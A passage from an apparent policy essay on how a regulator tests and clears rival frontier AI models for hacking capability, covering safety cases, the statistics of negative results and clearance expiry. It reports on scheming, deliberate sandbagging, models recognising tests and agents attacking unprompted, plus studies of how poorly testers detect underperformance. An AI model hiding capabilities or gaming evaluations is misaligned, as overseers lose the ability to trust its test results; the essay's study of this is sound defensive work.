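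To compare the choices, suppose two of five rivals have the capability and parallel testing takes five weeks. Each week that a harmless model spends under restriction counts as 1 unit of harm, and each week that a dangerous model spends unrestricted counts as 9.

| Interim rule | Weeks of wrongful restriction | Weeks of exposure | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict all five | 15 | 0 | 15 |
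| Restrict none | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Restrict the closest three, including both dangerous models | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Restrict the closest three, missing one dangerous model | 10 | 5 | 55 |

Restricting only the closest three rivals is better than restricting all five if the chance of missing one dangerous model is below 20% and the chance of missing both is negligible. A regulator could meet that standard when some rivals are generations behind. If all five are about level, it probably couldn't, and a short restriction on all of them would be safer.

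A rival needs watching if it could catch up with the reference model before the regulator finishes testing, so a longer test brings in rivals that are further behind. AISI found that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. At that pace, a five-week cyber test would end well before they caught up. If the lags were similar in biology, which AISI's data can't establish, a 26-week trial would give some rivals time to catch up. With a slow test, the regulator must therefore either restrict more rivals or act on written results alone.

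The regulator would also have to cover new releases. If it left a distant rival unrestricted based on the rival's current model, it should require the rival to submit its next model before launch. For open-weight models, it should not let the developer publish the weights until at least the automated tests are done. The testers' preliminary report on Kimi K3 and the date Moonshot had set for publishing the weights were only four days apart.

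Restricting everyone also slows the releases that make test results obsolete, although developers can keep training new models internally. But companies stay restricted for much longer if the regulator has only one team. If each rival stays restricted until its own test ends, five five-week tests impose 25 company-weeks of restriction when run in parallel and 75 when run in sequence. A regulator without the staff to test rivals in parallel should run the automated tests on all of them in the first two weeks, lift the restrictions on those that are far behind, and use its experts on the rest.

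## Can a finding that a rival lacks the capability be trusted?

A model that fails to break into a test network might still succeed under conditions the testers did not try, whereas a successful break-in proves that the model has the capability. A regulator that clears a rival because its model failed therefore has weaker evidence than one that restricts a rival because its model succeeded.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. A model that fails a test might still pass after further training, with a better harness, or if someone finds a new way of working with it. Testers have no principled way to tell when they have drawn out everything the model can do. One of the paper's examples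 is the hacking score that rose from 5% to 100% with better elicitation.

Barnett and Thiergart restrict this argument when the worry is misuse by people. Attackers have limited skill, time and money, so the regulator needs to know only what the model could do in their hands. Without this restriction, a regulator could not clear any model, since enough further training might teach almost any model almost anything.

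### How an inability argument works

A developer makes an *inability argument* when it claims that its model is safe because the model could not do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), from GovAI and AISI, give a template for such an argument about cyber-attacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable, and nuclear and aviation companies write them.

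| Step | What the developer claims | How the claim can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | It has found the easiest ways the model could help an attacker | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails these test tasks could not help with the real attack | The attack has another route, or the developer chose tasks its model does badly on |
| Elicitation | The testers got as much from the model as the attacker would | The harness was poor, or the model underperformed deliberately |
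| Margin | The threshold is low enough that some later improvement would not make the model dangerous | The improvement is larger than the margin |

In the worked example, the threat is a technical person with no hacking experience who uses the model to attack critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. The testers also need to know how well such a novice does without the model, and how well an apprentice hacker does. The argument holds if the model does not raise the novice to the apprentice's level.

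In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) identify three assumptions behind any finding that an existing model lacks a dangerous capability: the testers have considered every relevant threat, the proxy tasks are valid, and the elicitation is adequate. They want regulators to make developers state and justify these assumptions, and to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They think developers might be able to justify all three when the threat is people misusing the model, but they see no clear way to do so when the threat is the model acting on its own, because it might find ways to cause harm that no person had thought of.

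A proxy task is valid only if the real attack requires success at it. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble meeting this condition. The company claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It argued that a scheming model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that its tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of these.

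In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers objected that severe harm doesn't require stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. A model with privileged access to a company's systems might do similar damage even if it failed every stealth test.

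The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on those particular tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but could not tell whether the argument had affected the decision to deploy Gemini or was only research. Results from a cyber range should carry over to real attacks somewhat better than results from stealth tests, because breaking into a simulated network is closer to the actual harm.

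### Can the testers outdo the attackers?

According to *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, a test that fails to find a dangerous capability does limit the risk if the testers are at least as capable as the people who might misuse the model. The paper gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the likely terrorists combined, and each is probably more skilled. If someone publishes a better harness, both groups can use it, so the contractors stay ahead.

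Testers can also have advantages that attackers lack, such as being able to fine-tune the model and use it without safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart point out that an argument based on these advantages depends on nobody stealing the model's weights, because a thief would have the same advantages.

The condition is hard to meet when the attacker is a government. Goemans and colleagues note that a state may have a private collection of software flaws, and that training the model on them would bring out more of its capability than the testers' material did. States also keep their abilities secret, so testers can't know how good they need to be.

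A finding that an open-weight model lacks the capability is even harder to trust, because anyone can work on the model for years. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could assemble testers who match the entire machine learning research community. A team that tested Kimi K3 for a week could say what an attacker might do with a week's work, but not what thousands of people might get it to do by the following summer.

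Models can also attack without being asked, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. A model acting on its own might use abilities that testers never managed to bring out, even if the testers got more out of it than human attackers could.

A regulator could therefore judge a closed, well-guarded model safe from misuse by one group of attackers but not by another. It might reasonably conclude that an ordinary criminal could not use a rival's model to hack into a hospital's network, while making no claim about a foreign intelligence service that had stolen the weights.

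### What 41 failures show

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 built no attack of the most serious kind for any of the 41 flaws. Suppose these had been 41 independent trials, each with the same true chance of success $p$. The chance of failing all of them would be $(1-p)^{41}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/41} \approx 0.07.$$

A model with a true success rate of 7% would fail all 41 trials about one time in 20, and a model with a higher rate would fail them all less often. The testers could therefore say with 95% confidence (one-sided) that the true rate was below about 7%. That is not very reassuring, because an attacker with a 7% chance on each of ten tries has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take 299 trials without a success.

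The 41 tasks were not independent trials, so even the 7% limit implies more certainty than the results support. Each task involves a different flaw, and some are harder than others. According to CAISI, the flaws all date from after 2023 and come from V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. They are not a random sample of the software an attacker might choose, and an attacker would look for the easiest target.

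The results may also share a cause. For example, a model that had not learned how V8 manages memory might fail on most of the flaws. If the results had a correlation of 0.3, the 41 tasks would count as about three independent ones under the earlier formula for grouped runs, and three failures rule out very little. The harness can also be a shared cause. Anthropic's *exploit evals* describes runs that limit every model to 300 turns, which could stop a slow-working model on all 41 flaws.

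A narrow test can also make a close rival look far behind. According to the Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench*, Claude Mythos Preview reached the top level on 18 flaws, and GPT-5.5 reached it on one. Yet the two models did about equally well on AISI's cyber range in April. Both results could be right, since Mythos Preview may have been much better at writing browser exploits. But a regulator using only ExploitBench might have cleared GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, although both had finished the range.

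### How often would a cleared rival be dangerous?

The chance that a cleared model has the capability also depends on how likely that seemed before the test. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival's model has the capability, perhaps because its general ability is close to the reference model's. Suppose also that the test has a *sensitivity* of 70%, meaning it detects the capability in 70% of the models that have it, and a *specificity* of 95%, meaning it clears 95% of the models that don't.

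Out of 100 such rivals, 60 have the capability and the test misses 18 of them. The other 40 lack it, and the test clears 38. The test therefore clears 56 models in all, and the share of them that are dangerous is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.18}{0.56} \approx 32\%.$$

If a wrongful clearance is nine times as bad as a wrongful restriction, the regulator should clear a model only when the probability that it has the capability is below 10%. In this example, the rival would stay restricted even after passing the test. The test's sensitivity would have to be at least about 93% for a pass to justify clearing the model.

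| Chance before the test | Test catches 70% | Test catches 90% | Test catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| 60% | 32% | 14% | 7% |
| 90% | 74% | 49% | 32% |

The table gives the chance that a cleared rival has the capability, with specificity still at 95%. The same negative result justifies clearing a rival well behind the leaders but not one that is level with them.

The chance of missing at least one dangerous model rises with the number of rivals tested. If five rivals all have the capability and the test has an independent 70% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all five is $0.7^5$, or about 17%. On average, the regulator would clear 1.5 dangerous models.

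Misses may not be independent, though. If the common harness lacks a feature that every model needs, the test could miss the capability in all five rivals' models. A second negative result would lower the 32% to about 13% if the two tests' errors were unrelated, but rerunning the same harness with the same budget would barely lower it. The second test should therefore use different staff, tasks and tools.

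Sensitivity is the hardest of these figures to estimate, because measuring it requires models that are known to have the capability. The reference model is one, but the test may work better on it than on the rivals' models. Researchers can also build models with a hidden ability and see whether testers find it.

### Deliberate underperformance

A developer whose model is being tested knows that a positive result would lead to restrictions. It could supply a mediocre harness, withhold advice that would help the testers, or submit an early checkpoint that is weaker than the model it plans to sell. It could do any of these without telling an outright lie, just by putting less work into the test than it would for a paying customer.

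A regulator can choose the tasks itself, so the developer can't pick ones its model fails. To catch a developer that submits a weak checkpoint, the regulator could run a few ordinary benchmarks on the version it received and again on the product after launch. A large unexplained rise in scores would be grounds for withdrawing the clearance. The developer's internal test results could reveal the difference sooner, if the regulator can get them.

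A model may also sandbag without its developer's knowledge. It would first have to recognise that it was being tested, which models can sometimes do. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name. That doesn't show the agent would have underperformed, and the cheating AISI has recorded in its hacking tests was aimed at succeeding.

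*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, examined how well testers can detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and another team tried to identify those two. The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' activations, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models, and the only model it declared fit to deploy was one of the two that underperformed. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

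Recovering the hidden ability was much easier than detecting that a model was hiding it. When Taylor and colleagues trained the underperforming models on a single correct demonstration of the task, the models regained their full performance every time. The demonstration had to show the same kind of task as the test. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

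Techniques other than fine-tuning can also recover a hidden ability. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report that a technique for altering a model's internal workings recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost performance in eleven underperforming models.

Deliberate underperformance is still hard to detect from a model's answers alone. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrowed a check that psychologists use on patients who may be faking an impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test should score about as well as they would by guessing, so a much lower score suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. The check did not expose deliberate underperformance in the small language models studied.

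For a regulator, recovering a hidden capability matters more than detecting sandbagging. A regulator that can fine-tune a model and measure what it does afterwards doesn't need to prove that the model was sandbagging. The exception is a closed model whose developer never lets customers fine-tune it. Fine-tuning might give such a model an ability that it wasn't hiding and that no customer could reach, and the regulator would have to decide whether to count that ability.

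Taylor and colleagues took their demonstrations from a stronger model. After a trigger finding, a regulator would have a similar source in the reference model's successful runs, and could train a copy of each rival model on them. It would have to do this under tight security and delete the copies, since the training could pass one company's dangerous capability to a competitor.

In these studies, researchers made all the models underperform, and a model that did so for its own reasons might respond differently to training. Taylor and colleagues used only ten models across a practice round and the main game, too few to estimate how often detection works. Their tasks had clear correct answers, unlike much of the work in biology or AI research. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can train a model on examples that don't exist. If a model had discovered a new kind of attack, testers would have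 no demonstrations of it to use in training.

### Why a clearance expires

A finding that a model lacks a capability can go out of date if the developer changes the model after the test, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, whose later checkpoint completed a range that the earlier one had failed. People can also get better results from an unchanged model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites a test of 89 programming tasks on which one model's pass rate varied from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. If a regulator cleared a model using one of the weaker harnesses, someone else could make the clearance obsolete by releasing a better harness. Falling prices can also make a clearance obsolete, though more gradually, because a token budget that only a government could afford one year may be affordable for a criminal the next.

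Even when every tested model fails a benchmark, that result can become outdated within months. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models began solving some of the tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had solved some by the summer.

Safety engineers already expect this kind of change. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), British nuclear regulators have used safety cases since 1965, and safety-critical industries maintain a case throughout a system's life. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) requires a case to specify the conditions under which its argument is valid. For an AI model, these would include the version, the tools, the largest budget the testers tried and the attackers they considered.

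A clearance also needs an end date. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case asked for one. They noted that the company assumes, in its documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that if a model stays below an alert level, so will any model developed before the next regular test. The reviewers objected that developers are working to improve some of the abilities being tested, because customers want them.

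Extending the finding to future models requires further assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart explain that developers often test for *precursor* abilities, simpler skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. These tests give a warning only if the dangerous ability requires those skills and arrives noticeably later. If both appear in the same model generation, even a correct clearance of the previous model gives no warning about the new one.

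Redwood Research proposes repeating the tests as methods improve. This works as long as the model stays secure on its developer's servers, where the developer can tighten access if the results change. If someone steals the weights, the clearance should end immediately. The developer of an open-weight model can't tighten access once the weights are released.

### When absence is believable

The best evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability is failure at a much easier task that the dangerous one requires. A model that can't trigger a known software flaw probably can't turn one into full control of a browser. Kimi K3's failure is less convincing because it completed many of the earlier stages on ExploitBench. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model with partial skill at each part of a task might learn the rest while working on it.

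A large shortfall also makes sandbagging less plausible. Redwood Research argues that a model hiding its abilities on only a few tasks will have results that look strange beside its other scores, while if it underperforms on many, its developer will notice that the product is poor and train the problem away. A model that does badly at programming, long tasks and hacking, and loses customers as a result, is probably just weak.

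CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 at both software engineering and hacking. Moonshot had strong commercial reasons to improve the model's software engineering, so a regulator could have concluded with some confidence that it did not match the leading models at hacking. That conclusion would not have helped predict how well Kimi K3 could hack.

The shortfall has to exceed what better elicitation might add. A rough calculation can combine this with the pace of progress to give an end date. Let $H_A$ be the reference model's time horizon, $H_B$ the rival's, $E$ the factor by which better elicitation might raise the rival's horizon, and $d$ the doubling time for new models. The developer's later models should then stay below the reference model for about

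$$t = d\left(\log_2\frac{H_A}{H_B} - \log_2 E\right).$$

Suppose the reference model can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 16 hours, while the rival can complete only tasks that take 30 minutes. The rival's time horizon is 32 times shorter, a gap of five doublings. AISI's larger token budgets raised the leading models' horizon about sevenfold, so a regulator might allow a factor of eight, or three doublings, for better elicitation. That leaves two doublings, so at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the clearance could last about seven months.

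A rival with a four-hour horizon is two doublings short, which is less than the allowance, so the regulator could not clear it even for a day. The regulator could clear the weaker rival for seven months at most, because a new release can jump above the trend.

Allowing a factor of eight burdens developers because it keeps some harmless models under restriction. Better measurement would let the regulator use a smaller factor. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, describes quantitative methods that would reduce the need for large safety margins as an important open area.

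### From "not shown" to "ruled out"

A regulator could avoid overstating a negative result by choosing from a fixed set of findings, where each finding requires everything in the rows above it.

| Finding | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Not shown | The model failed a stated test under stated conditions |
| Not shown after a serious attempt | Safeguards-off access, several harnesses, budgets that a plausible attacker could afford, and a reference model that succeeds under the same conditions |
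| Unlikely | Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations, internal results from the developer that agree, and an estimate of how often the test misses the capability |
| Short by a stated margin | Failure on easier tasks that the dangerous one requires, and a shortfall larger than better elicitation would probably make up |
| Ruled out by a stated margin until a stated date | Secure weights, a named group of attackers, a forecast of progress, and a list of events that would end the clearance early |

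Kimi K3's zero on ExploitBench belongs in the top row because it comes from a quick, preliminary assessment. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is stronger evidence because AISI had turned off its safeguards and both Astra models succeeded on the same range. That failure still doesn't qualify for the second row because AISI thought Sol might have succeeded with more effort.

If a rival model is about as old as the reference model, it was fairly likely to have the capability to begin with, so neither of the top two findings should be enough to lift a restriction. A finding of "unlikely" could be enough if the regulator's estimate of the probability falls below the level at which lifting the restriction becomes the better choice. For a model several generations behind, a serious attempt to find the capability that finds nothing may bring the probability low enough.

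The bottom row takes considerable work. The outside review of Google DeepMind's argument alone took about four person-months, for one round of comments on one developer's model. The official who signs the clearance should also understand its weak points. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers write down what they do not understand about a system and whether it matters. In a clearance, that statement could list the harnesses testers did not try and the attackers they could not imitate.

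An open-weight model can't qualify for the bottom row, because its weights are public and can't be recalled once an end date passes. Before letting a developer release one, a regulator would need a margin wide enough to cover every improvement users might make while the model remained useful to them.
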